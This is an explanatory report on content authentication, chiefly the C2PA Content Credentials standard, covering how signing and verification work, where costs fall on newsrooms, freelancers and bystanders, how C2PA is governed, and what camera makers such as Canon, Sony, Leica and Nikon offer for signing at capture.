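# Who Pays for Content Authentication, and Who Is Left Out

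## How content authentication works and where its costs arise

Content authentication is the practice of showing where a photo, video or recording came from and what has happened to it since. There are three main approaches. Signed provenance attaches to the file a tamper-evident record of its origin and editing history. Verified capture creates that record inside the camera or phone when someone takes the picture. Detection estimates from the pixels or sound whether software generated or altered the content, without relying on a record.

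Suppose a bystander at a march takes a phone photo that appears to show a police officer striking a man who is already on the ground. The police department says the picture is AI-generated. A stranger in another city has to decide whom to believe. It would help to know whether a camera recorded the scene, whether anyone altered the file afterwards, when the photo was taken, who was holding the phone, and whether the scene was what it looks like. No existing system supplies all of this information, and some of it costs far more to supply than the rest.

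### Signing and checking, step by step

The main standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body under the Linux Foundation. The standard is also called C2PA, and its records are known publicly as Content Credentials. Suppose the bystander's phone supports them.

First the phone computes a hash of the image. A hash function turns any file into a short, fixed-length string of digits, and changing even one pixel changes the string. Nobody has a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash, so the hash identifies that exact file.

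Next the phone writes the manifest, the bundle of statements that accompanies the picture. In a similar example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera or phone records details about itself, a thumbnail and the hashes. Every manifest must contain at least two statements, one listing actions such as "created" or "edited" and the other holding the hash that ties the manifest to the file (C2PA, 2025).

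The phone then signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can test the signature with the matching public key, which is in a signing certificate issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for whoever holds the key. The phone embeds the signed manifest in the image file, which typically adds only kilobytes, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. A signature without a trusted time-stamp stops validating when its certificate expires, so the phone also needs a time-stamp, normally from an online service, to show that it signed while the certificate was valid. If the phone is offline, it can fetch the time-stamp later, provided the certificate has not expired by then.

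The stranger now opens the file in a checking tool. The tool recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key. Finally, it traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it and looks for that authority on C2PA's trust list.

If a newsroom crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as part of the history. Software that does not support the standard does not record the crop, and under C2PA the next signer implicitly vouches for any unrecorded changes.

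### "Valid", "trusted" and nothing at all

A checking tool can report that a picture's credentials are valid, that they are trusted, or that it found none. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) uses "valid" to mean that the manifest is intact and that nobody has tampered with it or with the picture since signing. "Trusted" credentials meet the same conditions and also have a certificate from an authority on the trust list.

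Anyone, including a forger, can produce a valid manifest with open-source software and a certificate from outside the list. A valid result therefore shows the stranger that the file has not changed since somebody signed it, but very little about who signed it. For the result to be trusted as well as valid, the maker of the phone or app has to take its product through C2PA's conformance program, because the listed authorities issue certificates only to products that have passed. Since C2PA certifies products, the bystander can get a trusted result only by using a certified phone or app.

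The specification lets a checking tool accept signers not covered by the list. The tool may recognize extra authorities, and it may keep a private "address book" of individual signers its user has chosen to trust. An editor who knows the bystander could add the bystander to it. But C2PA forbids tool makers to ship the address book with names already in it, so the stranger in another city starts with an empty one.

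C2PA's own documents give conflicting advice on how a stranger should treat a picture with no credentials. The deployment guidance, dated July 2026, recommends caution towards content whose credentials are missing or invalid. The explainer begins its answer to whether people should distrust such media with "Maybe". It then says that C2PA does not intend to create a two-tier system, and advises against assuming anything about a file merely because it lacks credentials. A viewer who follows the deployment guidance will trust the bystander's picture less if the phone was too old to sign it, which is the outcome the explainer says C2PA does not intend.

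### How much stands behind a signature

C2PA grades signing products by assurance level, which records how well a product protects its keys and its signing process. Level 1 has more flexible requirements, while Level 2 requires stricter controls backed by hardware, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, by the certificate authority SSL.com. The certificate includes the level, so a checking tool can read it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *C2PA conformance program*, notes that an individual copy of a product may get a lower level than the product's maximum. That could happen when the same app runs on a phone with weaker hardware.

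Certification has guaranteed less than it appears to. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of checking tools and an early version of the conformance program. It found that the program certified products without technical review, that approved checking tools gave conflicting results, and that these tools accepted signatures made with certificates already known to be compromised. Version 2.3 adopted some of the paper's fixes and the standard has since reached version 2.4, so some of these findings may be out of date.

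Withdrawing bad certificates can also harm customers who did nothing wrong. Nikon withdrew certificates in 2025 after a photographer found a security flaw in one of its cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the company telling customers that the credentials on pictures they had already taken no longer counted as proof of provenance.

To protect privacy, the core standard identifies the signing product but not the people involved. A person or publisher who wants to be named can add an identity assertion, which is a second signature inside the manifest. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* defines this extension and specifies that each assertion lets exactly one credential holder sign a list of the manifest's statements. Being named benefits a newspaper but may endanger a bystander who has just photographed a police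 officer.

### Signing at the moment of capture

A newsroom can sign a file long after someone else made it, but it can then vouch only for what it believes about the file's origin. Verified capture avoids this problem by signing the picture inside the device, before anyone can open it in an editor. The reliability of that signature then depends on the device's security.

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes what Google did to reach Level 2 on its Pixel phones. A security chip generates and stores the keys. Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate, the phone has to prove that it is a genuine device running an approved version of Android, and that the app requesting the certificate is registered. A protected clock supplies time-stamps when there is no signal. Each photo gets its own key and certificate, because an adversary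 could otherwise compare keys to link a photo that someone posts under their real name to one they post anonymously.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), argues that there is no cheap way to authenticate media reliably. It concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and that trustworthy capture needs secure hardware inside the device. If this is right, a bystander with an older phone cannot reach that standard by installing an app.

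Content authentication can also fail. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) displayed an AI-generated image with credentials that presented it as an unedited photograph from a phone camera app certified at Level 2. *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that developers raised a simpler concern about Apple's new camera mode, that someone might photograph a screen. The mode signs photos at the sensor with Apple's own signature, outside C2PA's trust arrangements. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 the service covers only still images.

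### What a signature leaves open, and what detection adds

If everything works, the stranger has good reason to think that a certified phone recorded this image and that nobody has changed it since. That doesn't establish whether the officer struck the man. The participants could have staged the scene, the frame could leave out what happened a second earlier, or a false caption could give the wrong city and year. C2PA says that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is true or accurate. According to Young and colleagues, trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. That works well enough when the signer is a newspaper with a reputation, but a phone's signature only gives the viewer information about the device and the file it recorded.

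Detection relies on the picture itself, so it can be tried on unsigned content. Software or a human analyst looks for traces of generation or editing and gives an estimate, always with some rate of error. Some detectors recognise only one company's output. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Google's Gemini chatbot correctly identified every image from Google's own generator, even with the watermark removed. But Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors. The bystander needs to show that no generator made the picture, which clean results from six detectors cannot do.

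### How the record gets lost

When the bystander posts the signed picture online, its record may be lost. Platforms routinely make smaller or more compressed copies of uploads. A copy looks the same but has a different hash, and a platform that does not support the standard tends to drop or break the manifest. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest. Saving a file can also remove the credentials. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, that kept its credentials when saved with the download button but lost them with the browser's "Save as". C2PA states in its security documentation that the standard does not protect against complete removal of a manifest.

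The Washington Post posted one credentialed Sora video to eight social platforms using default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them, according to the text of the article in the AI Incident Database. Support for credentials was still uneven in March 2026, when Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* audited five platforms. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a commentary on that audit by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, notes that Pinterest detected the C2PA data on OpenAI's images but missed it on Google's. California's AI Transparency Act may change this. As Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, the act will require large platforms to retain provenance data from January 2027 where technically feasible.

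C2PA lets a checking tool recover a lost manifest by looking up a stored copy in an online repository. The tool finds the copy using either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark hides an identifier in the pixels, where it can survive a screenshot. The fingerprint is a number computed from the content so that near-copies give matching results, and it requires no change to the picture.

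Watermarks and fingerprints both cost money, and neither is foolproof. Watermarks hold very little data, and a capable attacker can remove or forge them. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so a person should review them, and Young and colleagues warn that keeping enough material for that review can raise storage costs significantly. Somebody also has to run the repositories. C2PA doesn't prescribe a central one and leaves operators to set their own privacy policies.

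### Who gets the bill

Cost incidence means who bears a cost in the end, rather than who first receives the bill. Economists apply the idea to taxes. A shop hands over the sales tax, but its customers may pay most of it through higher prices. The same is true of authentication. Assume that a phone maker spends $40 million on signing hardware and certification, sells 20 million phones, and raises its price by $1.50. The cost is $2 a phone, so buyers bear three-quarters of it and the company's owners bear the rest. This calculation leaves out a bystander whose old phone cannot sign pictures, and who now spends an afternoon persuading an editor that a picture is real.

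That afternoon is a cost too, so it helps to separate four kinds.

Money is the most visible. C2PA charges no licence fee for using the standard, while certificate authorities set their own prices for certificates.

Labour is easier to overlook. A company applying to the conformance program signs a legal agreement, documents its security architecture and answers questions from the program's staff. A newsroom has to set up its editing process so that every step preserves the record.

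Applicants need more than money to be eligible for the program. It opened in June 2025, and C2PA reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and applicants faced a queue.

Exposure is what a person must reveal to be believed, such as a name, place or time. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms lists loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

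Content authentication can involve a tradeoff between money and privacy. Google spends money on engineering to give every photo a separate certificate, which spares users some loss of privacy. A free app that required a verified name would save users money but reduce their privacy.

The table lists the stages involved in authenticating a picture like the bystander's, from the writing of the standard to the picture's display on a stranger's screen. The last column is a judgement about who ultimately bears each cost, since no invoice records this.

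| Stage | Who is first billed | Main kinds of cost | Who may bear it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the standard | C2PA's members, in dues and staff time | Money, labour | Those members' customers |
| Certifying tools | Makers of cameras, phones, apps and editing software | Money, labour, eligibility | Buyers of the tools; users of products that never qualify |
| Capturing | The photographer, or an employer who buys the device | Money, eligibility, exposure | The photographer; people in the picture |
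| Publishing | The newsroom or other publisher | Money, labour | Subscribers, staff, freelancers |
| Distributing | Platforms and repository operators | Money, labour | Publishers and viewers, when a platform drops the record |
| Checking | The viewer, editor or court | Labour, money for experts | The person whose picture is unsigned |

Those who pay at the first stage have most of the influence over the rules. C2PA had over 300 participating organisations, institutions and individuals in September 2025, but a steering committee of 11 governed it. TikTok joined that committee in July 2026 by upgrading its membership (C2PA, 2026).

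The cost of the last stage, checking the picture, depends heavily on whether the manifest survived the earlier stages. If it did, the stranger can upload the picture to a free website and read the result. If it didn't, an editor has to telephone the bystander, look for other footage of the march, compare the buildings in the background and perhaps hire an analyst. An editor on deadline may decide that the picture isn't worth the effort, and the bystander then goes unheard.

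## What a newsroom pays for a trusted signature, and who sets the terms

A newspaper that publishes the bystander's picture can sign it too, so readers who have never heard of the bystander can rely on the newspaper's name. The newspaper pays nothing to read or use the C2PA standard. Getting other people's checking tools to recognize its signature as trusted is harder. Most of the expense comes from changing the systems that carry a picture from the photo desk to the website.

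### An open standard without open admission

C2PA is an open standard, which means anyone may read it and build products that follow it. But admission is not open, because checking tools do not trust signatures from everyone who follows the standard.

C2PA's charter, published by its legal home, the Joint Development Foundation, requires companies that help write the standard to license the patents needed to use it without charging royalties, with limited exceptions. A software company can build a signing product without joining C2PA. If it also skips the conformance program, it can declare for itself that the product meets the standard. C2PA advises buyers of such products to ask for a demonstration or screenshots, and warns that the results may not always work with other companies' tools. Unless the product passes the conformance program, its signatures will not count as trusted.

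News publishers used to have an easier way to get a trusted signature. Under earlier versions of the standard, a publisher on the Verified News Publishers List, kept by the news standards body IPTC, could sign manifests with its own certificate. C2PA now allows only certified hardware and software to sign manifests, and the publisher's name has moved into the identity assertion. In January 2026 the current trust list replaced an interim one, and checking tools no longer have to accept signatures that depend on the interim list. C2PA says some tools will still accept the older signatures but may flag them as legacy, and no tool will trust anything signed after an old certificate expires. Early adopters therefore have to pay some of the joining costs twice.

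Some vetting makes sense because forgers can sign files too. But the program examines how a product protects its keys, and the certificate authority examines whether its maker is a real organisation. A well-organised liar could pass both checks, and an honest reporter without a company or software product has nothing to submit. The World Privacy Forum similarly complains that certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted, and that a file can lose trust merely because it lacks C2PA data.

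### Two routes for a publisher

In its 8 July 2026 answers to publishers' questions, IPTC (2026) describes two ways for a newsroom to sign its work. It can put its own signing tool through the conformance program and sign with its own C2PA certificate, as IPTC did for the images on its blog. Or it can buy software that has already passed and add an identity assertion naming itself as the publisher, which requires a separate identity certificate. IPTC recommends the second option.

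Newsrooms that follow this advice have few suppliers to choose from. IPTC lists seven certified commercial products that a newsroom could connect to its systems. IPTC knows of only one, the Trufo Provenance Platform, that has built-in support for the identity assertions it recommends. Trufo is also one of the four certificate authorities that IPTC endorses for identity certificates, along with DigiCert, GlobalSign and SSL.com. IPTC invites readers to suggest other tools, so the list may be incomplete. Still, in the summer of 2026 a newsroom without its own engineers had little power to bargain over price.

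The publisher can then apply to join the Verified News Publishers List, which now covers identity certificates. It fills in a short form and a questionnaire about its company and news output, and IPTC decides whether to admit it. Inclusion confirms the publisher's identity, not the quality or truth of its journalism. It is still useful because the identity assertion standard requires every compliant checking tool to support the list.

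IPTC names eight publishers from the list's early phase: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, France Télévisions, Ireland's RTÉ, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, and the news agencies AFP and NTB. All are public broadcasters or news agencies based in Europe or Canada. More publishers were joining. IPTC's description of the application mentions no membership requirement, but members get a say in how the list develops and access to some otherwise private guidance. IPTC's *Become a Member* lists 2026 prices of €5,170 a year for a company with full voting rights, €1,720 with limited rights and €215 for an individual.

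### What it costs to get certified

An identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, depending on the certificate authority, according to IPTC's July 2026 answers. IPTC gives no price for the software. C2PA lists no fee for the conformance program in its FAQs, but says the price of a signing certificate may vary with the assurance level.

C2PA may also be badly placed to negotiate a low rate for small publishers. Its members include several companies that sell certificates, and an older version of its charter explicitly barred members from discussing product pricing with one another. The October 2025 version has no such clause and refers instead to the Joint Development Foundation's antitrust policy. Such rules are a normal precaution against price-fixing.

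For a newsroom that certifies its own tool, staff time is likely to cost more than the certificate. The newsroom has to write a security document explaining how the tool generates its keys, where it stores them and what prevents someone from signing without permission. Small newsrooms rarely employ anyone who could write this without help, though SSL.com gives its premium customers templates and access to specialists. According to SSL.com's guide, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a successful applicant then takes its conformance letter to a certificate authority, which checks the organisation's registration and contact details and validates the product.

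The program may demand less proof than its paperwork suggests. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarises a talk given the month before the launch, reports that applicants in the first phase would simply assert that they met the requirements, because auditing was complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. That fits the finding by Golaszewski and colleagues that the early program certified products without technical review. C2PA nevertheless tells buyers that a pass provides "an independent signal" that a product works correctly. If the program still relies on applicants' word, small organisations are bearing the cost of a certification process that gives the public limited protection. Proper audits would protect the public better but make certification more expensive.

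A newsroom that wants to certify its own tool also faces a queue. Thirty-one companies passed in the program's first eleven months, fewer than three a month. At that rate, it would take over three and a half years to get through the 120 or more still interested in May 2026. This estimate is crude, because some of those companies will never apply and C2PA expects the number of assessed products to rise sharply. But a newsroom that wanted to certify its own tool before an election in late 2026 could not have counted on doing so, which is another reason to buy software that has already passed.

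### A free certificate for products that have already passed

In 2026, SSL.com's chief executive, Grove, announced in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that the company would stop charging makers of certified products for a one-year Level 1 signing certificate. Grove argues that each layer of rigour adds cost, and that a standard priced for large companies will stall because much of the inventive work comes from small teams. Grove hopes Content Credentials will become as ordinary as website encryption, for which the non-profit Let's Encrypt provides free certificates.

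The company's published terms for the offer differ. Grove's announcement includes up to 10,000 time-stamps with each certificate, and the conformance guide gives 10,000 a year. SSL.com's product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, allows 2,500 a year. The page also gives both May and June 2026 as the starting date.

The smaller allowance of 2,500 time-stamps a year would not last a daily newspaper long. Websites usually store several copies of each picture for different screen sizes, and IPTC advises publishers to sign all of them. Assuming each picture has five copies, each with its own time-stamp, 2,500 time-stamps cover 500 pictures a year, or fewer than ten a week, while 10,000 cover about 38 a week.

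The free offer leaves out Level 2 certificates, certificates for devices such as cameras, and help with conformance. Only paying customers get technical support, automation, service guarantees and warranties. Applicants must already have a conformance record, so the offer doesn't reduce the paperwork or shorten the queue to get one.

A newsroom that follows IPTC's advice to buy software benefits even less, because the software's maker holds the signing certificate. The newsroom saves money only if the maker lowers its price. It still has to buy an identity certificate, which SSL.com sells separately.

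### Fitting signatures into a newsroom

Whichever route a publisher takes, IPTC says that most of the cost will be the effort of fitting the signing system into the newsroom's production process. It doesn't estimate how much money or time this will take.

When a newspaper publishes the bystander's picture, an editor crops it and the content management system generates copies for phones and laptops. A delivery network, a set of servers that speeds up the website, may then compress those copies again. Any of these steps can remove the manifest, so engineers have to change the settings of each system, arrange for every copy to carry a signature, and check that later software updates don't undo these changes.

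Broadcasters have longer production chains. In *Content Credentials breaks through but can it achieve industrial scale?*, Pennington (2025) reported in March 2025 that no broadcaster had yet put C2PA into operation, including the BBC, which helped found the coalition. Charlie Halford, a research engineer at the BBC, said that making every editing step compliant would be expensive because few suppliers supported the standard. The BBC also uses some custom software that nobody else can change. Tami Hoffman of ITN, a British television news producer, said that C2PA would require a lot of upfront resources for hardware, and more to introduce it across a newsroom's entire workflow, which was "holding a lot of newsrooms back".

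Halford expected newsrooms' costs to fall, perhaps to zero, as suppliers added support to ordinary editing products. By July 2026, IPTC listed Adobe's Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere as supporting the standard, and said that the makers of Photo Mechanic and Fotoware, two picture-management products common in newsrooms, had added support or were working on it. This support doesn't help with software a broadcaster wrote for itself.

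Signing also creates editorial work, because somebody has to decide, item by item, what information to pass on. Halford gave the example of footage that arrives from the field with exact GPS coordinates, which could endanger the crew or a contributor. C2PA provides a way to redact such details, but IPTC says many tools don't yet implement it well. It therefore recommends that publishers remove all existing C2PA data when they publish a story and attach a new manifest containing only what they are willing to vouch for.

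This approach protects sources, and it is probably cheaper because the newsroom can concentrate on one signing step at the end. Readers can still confirm that the newspaper vouches for the picture, but the public record no longer lets them trace it independently to the camera.

A working system can be narrow. France Télévisions, for example, signs its daily news broadcast as a single finished video file, which avoids having to make every editing step compliant. The European Broadcasting Union gave it an innovation award for the work. AFP has provided IPTC with a signed test image, and CBC/Radio-Canada runs a public website where it shares what it has learned about provenance. These activities don't show how much of either organisation's daily output is signed, and neither does a place on IPTC's list.

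### Three publishers compared

The example below shows how these costs might fall on publishers of different sizes. All of its inputs are assumed. The identity certificate prices fall within IPTC's range, but the other figures are only plausible guesses. The broadcaster certifies its own tool, while the local outlet and the freelancer buy certified software.

| | National broadcaster | Twelve-person local outlet | Freelancer |
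|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue (assumed) | $500 million | $900,000 | $40,000 |
| Identity certificate, per year (assumed) | $2,000 | $500 | $300 |
| Signing certificate or software, per year (assumed) | $10,000 | $3,000 | $600 |
| Work in the first year (assumed) | 100 engineering weeks at $3,000 | 6 engineering weeks at $3,000 | 1 week of own time at $800 |
| Upkeep in each later year (assumed) | 25 weeks, $75,000 | 2 weeks, $6,000 | Half a week, $400 |
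| First-year cost (calculated) | $312,000 | $21,500 | $1,700 |
| Share of revenue, first year (calculated) | 0.06% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Cost in each later year (calculated) | $87,000 | $9,500 | $1,300 |
| Share of revenue, later years (calculated) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The broadcaster spends far more money, but the first year's cost is about 38 times as large a share of the local outlet's revenue. Much of the work is the same whether a newsroom publishes ten pictures a day or a thousand, because someone still has to learn the standard, choose a supplier and test the website.

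The gap would remain even if the assumptions were far off. For the broadcaster to spend the same share of its revenue as the local outlet, its first-year project would have to take nearly 4,000 engineering weeks instead of 100. Even with free software and engineering, the local outlet would spend almost as large a share of its revenue on its $500 certificate as the broadcaster spends on its whole project.

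Many small outlets, though, rent an off-the-shelf publishing system, and its supplier could spread the cost of adding signatures across its customers. If a supplier spent $300,000 on the work and had 2,000 newsroom customers, it could recover the money by charging each of them $150 once. Halford's hope that suppliers will absorb the work is therefore more realistic for a small outlet with standard software than for the BBC, which has its own. But it depends on suppliers thinking that local newspapers want the feature.

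A newspaper that follows IPTC's advice will strip a freelancer's manifest before publication, so readers will never see the signature the freelancer paid for. The signature may still reassure the picture editor, and it may help when the freelancer publishes independently.

IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, on a cheaper arrangement. The photographer proves their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs the picture publicly. This costs the photographer little and keeps their name out of the file. The bystander at the march could stay anonymous the same way. But the photographer gains credibility only for that one picture, and has to find an editor willing to take part.

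### Who votes on the rules

C2PA sells influence over the standard at three levels. The prices below come from a C2PA membership presentation current in June 2025 and exclude the separate Linux Foundation membership that paying members need. Non-profits have a cheaper tier. Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (29 October 2025) lists a higher steering fee of $35,000 and leaves the other fees unchanged.

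| Level | Yearly fee, June 2025 | How to join | What the member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | $27,000 | By invitation | Join and vote in any working group; govern C2PA; give final approval to the standard |
| General | $5,000 | By application | Join and vote in any working group |
| Contributor | $0 | Open to all | Propose material in working groups the committee designates, without a vote when consensus fails |

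A working group drafts each change and tries to reach consensus on it. If it can't, the change needs three-quarters of the votes of the group's active steering and general members. The steering committee then decides whether to adopt the change, again by consensus if possible and by a three-quarters vote if not. Under the October 2025 agreement, only steering members can appeal a committee decision, and only over procedural faults.

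Trust Over IP describes the same committee as the governing authority of the conformance program, which a task force administers. The committee therefore has the final say over what the standard contains and over the program that decides whose products may produce trusted signatures.

As of November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven steering members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. The BBC is the only news publisher. If all eleven are active, a contested decision needs nine votes, so any three members can block it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok each own a large social platform, counting YouTube and LinkedIn, and could together block a rule they opposed. Outsiders would struggle to learn whether this has ever happened, because members may not disclose unpublished discussions without approval.

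The Associated Press, Bloomberg, Japan's NHK and Germany's WDR are general members, so they can vote in working groups. AFP, CBC/Radio-Canada, France Télévisions and the New York Times are contributors and cannot. The $5,000 fee is unlikely to deter organisations of that size. For a small publisher, the main expense would be paying someone to attend technical meetings for years.

C2PA doesn't collect much money from its members either. At the October 2025 prices, eleven steering and 37 general members would pay about $570,000 a year in total, before any non-profit discounts. Any of the largest companies on the committee could easily pay that alone. These companies contribute engineers and, more importantly, products with enormous numbers of users. A standard for labelling media needs the companies that make the cameras, editing software and feeds, which is a fair reason to give them seats.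 But it doesn't explain why news publishers should have only one of the eleven seats, when news was one of the main reasons for creating the standard.

### What civil society obtained

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, has been part of C2PA since the coalition formed in 2021. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) is WITNESS's account of what it achieved there. Both authors work for WITNESS, so they are partly assessing their own influence, but they are frank about its limits.

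WITNESS's earliest success was the coalition's guiding principles, which mention privacy, the needs of users around the world and the potential for misuse. When a proposed feature threatened privacy, WITNESS could cite a principle the companies had already accepted. It also pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs. WITNESS led the task force's assessment of how people might misuse the standard, consulting groups in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The assessment describes 38 potential harms, ranging from the denial of important services to physical harm, and suggests responses to each. WITNESS also helped write early versions of the explainer for general readers.

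Much of this work produced non-binding documents, so product makers can ignore the guidance on privacy and interface design. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory worry that companies could even cite such documents as proof that they had dealt with human rights. In June 2025 they thought it was too early to tell whether C2PA would give the recommended protections priority over commercial pressure. They attribute their influence to arriving early, having specialist knowledge and having funding that was adequate "though still insufficient", a combination few other groups will have.

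WITNESS next wanted an independent body to examine products that meet the technical rules but cause harm. The body would be separate from C2PA, the companies that build products and the certificate authorities, and its members would come from different parts of the world. Its findings could lead to a product losing its certificate. This would give people outside the steering committee some power over admission, which WITNESS lacks as a general member without a seat on the committee. As of June 2025, the proposal was still conceptual.

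### Who gains from a signed picture

Publishers pay to create signatures that platforms can read for free. IPTC advertises the advantages to platforms. They can automatically label content as AI-generated, as TikTok does when an uploaded file is marked that way, and show users where a picture came from. Their moderators also get more evidence for distinguishing verified publishers from unknown sources, which IPTC describes as "reducing the moderation burden". Platforms have to build software to read the credentials, but C2PA's arrangements don't require them to pay the publishers who supplied the information.

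Some platforms also add to the publisher's costs. LinkedIn shows a small icon on pictures with valid credentials, but IPTC notes that the site removes the C2PA data from the displayed image, so a reader can't check that copy in another tool. IPTC suggests that publishers recover lost manifests with watermarks or fingerprints, but says the available watermarking systems are commercial. A publisher may therefore have to pay for watermarking as well as signing.

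Publishers that pay for a trusted signature get protection for their brand in return. A forger can copy the BBC's logo and typeface in minutes but can't produce the BBC's signature without its private key. IPTC presents its list partly as a defence against imposters. Because the signature travels with the file, it can also lead a reader back to the original when somebody reposts a clip with a misleading caption. Halford was researching this use at the BBC. Publishers can also attach copyright terms and instructions about AI training. In July 2026 the European Commission was considering including one such format among the recognised ways to opt out of training.

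This may justify the expense for a large publisher. If the broadcaster in the worked example faces even a few serious impersonations a year, $87,000 for upkeep seems reasonable. The case is weaker for the local outlet, which pays a much larger share of its income. Forgers also presumably have less reason to imitate a name that few people recognise.

Brand protection also depends on what the audience sees. A fake BBC clip has no BBC signature, but that warns viewers only if they expect real BBC clips to have one and can check for it. As of July 2026, most people would see Content Credentials only if they installed a browser extension or visited a site that displays them. Experiments have separately tested whether people trust labelled content more when they do see the label.

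IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA data will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy, and it expects audiences to grow more suspicious of unsigned content. If that happens, the broadcaster's investment will start to pay off because unsigned fakes will look suspicious, but so will genuine pictures from a twelve-person newspaper that couldn't afford to sign them. The newspaper may then have to buy a signature just to keep the credibility it has now.

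## Cameras and phones that sign at the moment of capture

A newspaper can sign the bystander's picture only after an editor has decided to believe it. A signature from the bystander's own device could give the editor evidence to use in making that decision. For this to work, the device must be able to sign, its maker must allow the bystander to turn signing on, and other people's checking tools must trust the signature. A camera that "supports C2PA" may meet only the first of these conditions.

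### Canon's newsroom customers

In May 2026, Canon introduced an Authenticity Imaging System for two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II (Canon, 2026). The system issues certificates, adds time-stamps from outside authorities and lets a newsroom check a picture's history before publishing it. Reuters tested the cameras before the launch and found that they generated provenance data reliably. Canon offers the system to news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Customers have to pay to activate C2PA on the camera, but Canon gave no price in its announcement.

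A wedding photographer with an R5 Mark II therefore has everything needed to sign a picture except permission. An American newspaper that owned many of these cameras also lacked permission when the rollout began.

Canon has decent reasons to start with newsrooms. A news agency's reputation suffers if one of its photographers signs something false, and Canon knows which customers to contact if the system has a flaw. But Canon names government, healthcare and research as fields for possible expansion, and these are also made up of institutions. The announcement offers nothing to freelancers who have spent thousands of dollars on the same camera.

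### Sony's offer to individuals

In January 2025 Sony likewise offered signing only to selected news organisations and their staff photographers, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Seeks Image Authenticity with a1, a1 II, and a9 III Firmware* (2025). By mid-2026 photojournalists could buy a licence too.

The licence did not guarantee a trusted signature. Sony supplied a free default certificate that let the camera sign in C2PA format and start an editing history. But Sony warned that this certificate did not guarantee a valid C2PA signature, and told anyone who needed that guarantee to use a certificate "equivalent to a trustlist". A photojournalist who paid for the licence and signed every photo with the default certificate could still send out pictures that other people's checking tools would not report as trusted.

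Sony sells news organisations subscriptions to its Image Validation Site, which is another way to check those pictures. The site tests Sony's own in-camera signature and the time supplied by Sony's server, and uses depth information from the sensor to judge whether the camera was pointing at a real scene or at a screen. The newsroom pays for this subscription on top of what the photographer pays to record the evidence. Without a subscription, the recipient can check only the C2PA editing history.

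On 2 December 2026 Sony opened the scheme to individual photographers. Yang Cheng, a senior vice president at Sony Electronics, said that "most photographers do not have an institution behind them" (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). The licence to sign still images costs $24.99 a year before tax and works on ten camera models (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*).

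To share the results, the photographer also needs a plan for Camera Verify, which produces a web page reporting that a compatible Sony camera took the picture and summarising any edits. The free plan gives one credit a month for issuing these reports, after a first-month bonus of 30. The $7.99 monthly plan gives 30 credits a month, and the $19.99 plan gives 100. Including the licence, the two paid plans cost about $121 and $265 a year.

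That is cheap for a working professional who already owns one of the cameras, but it suits a bystander less well. Photographers can hide some details in a Camera Verify report, but the report identifies whoever issued it, and someone who has just photographed a police officer may not want to be identified. The report is also hosted at a web address, so it helps only viewers who receive the link with the picture. Sony describes the camera's signature as "proprietary" and "C2PA-compliant", but this describes only the signature's format. A viewer who relies on the report is trusting Sony's website, regardless of what a C2PA tool shows about the file.

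The bystander would also have to take a still picture, because Sony sells video signing only to news organisations. The α7 V's firmware can already sign video, but Sony tells customers in Thailand that it has yet to decide when anyone other than certain media outlets may buy the licence. A bystander filming the march with an α7 V therefore couldn't sign the footage, though someone working for one of those outlets could do so with the same camera.

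### Leica and Nikon

Leica sets the fewest conditions for customers who want to sign their photos. It builds signing into several cameras, and some models come with the feature unlocked, according to *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (neogeoq, 2025). Owners don't need an employer or an application form to use it. The obstacle is the price of the camera, usually several thousand dollars.

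From 27 August 2025, ordinary owners of one Nikon camera, the Z6III, could request a signing certificate through the company's online service, as Nikon announced with that day's firmware release. The camera cost $2,697 in the United States that September, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Eight days after the launch, Nikon confirmed a flaw that had let a photographer get the camera to sign a false image.

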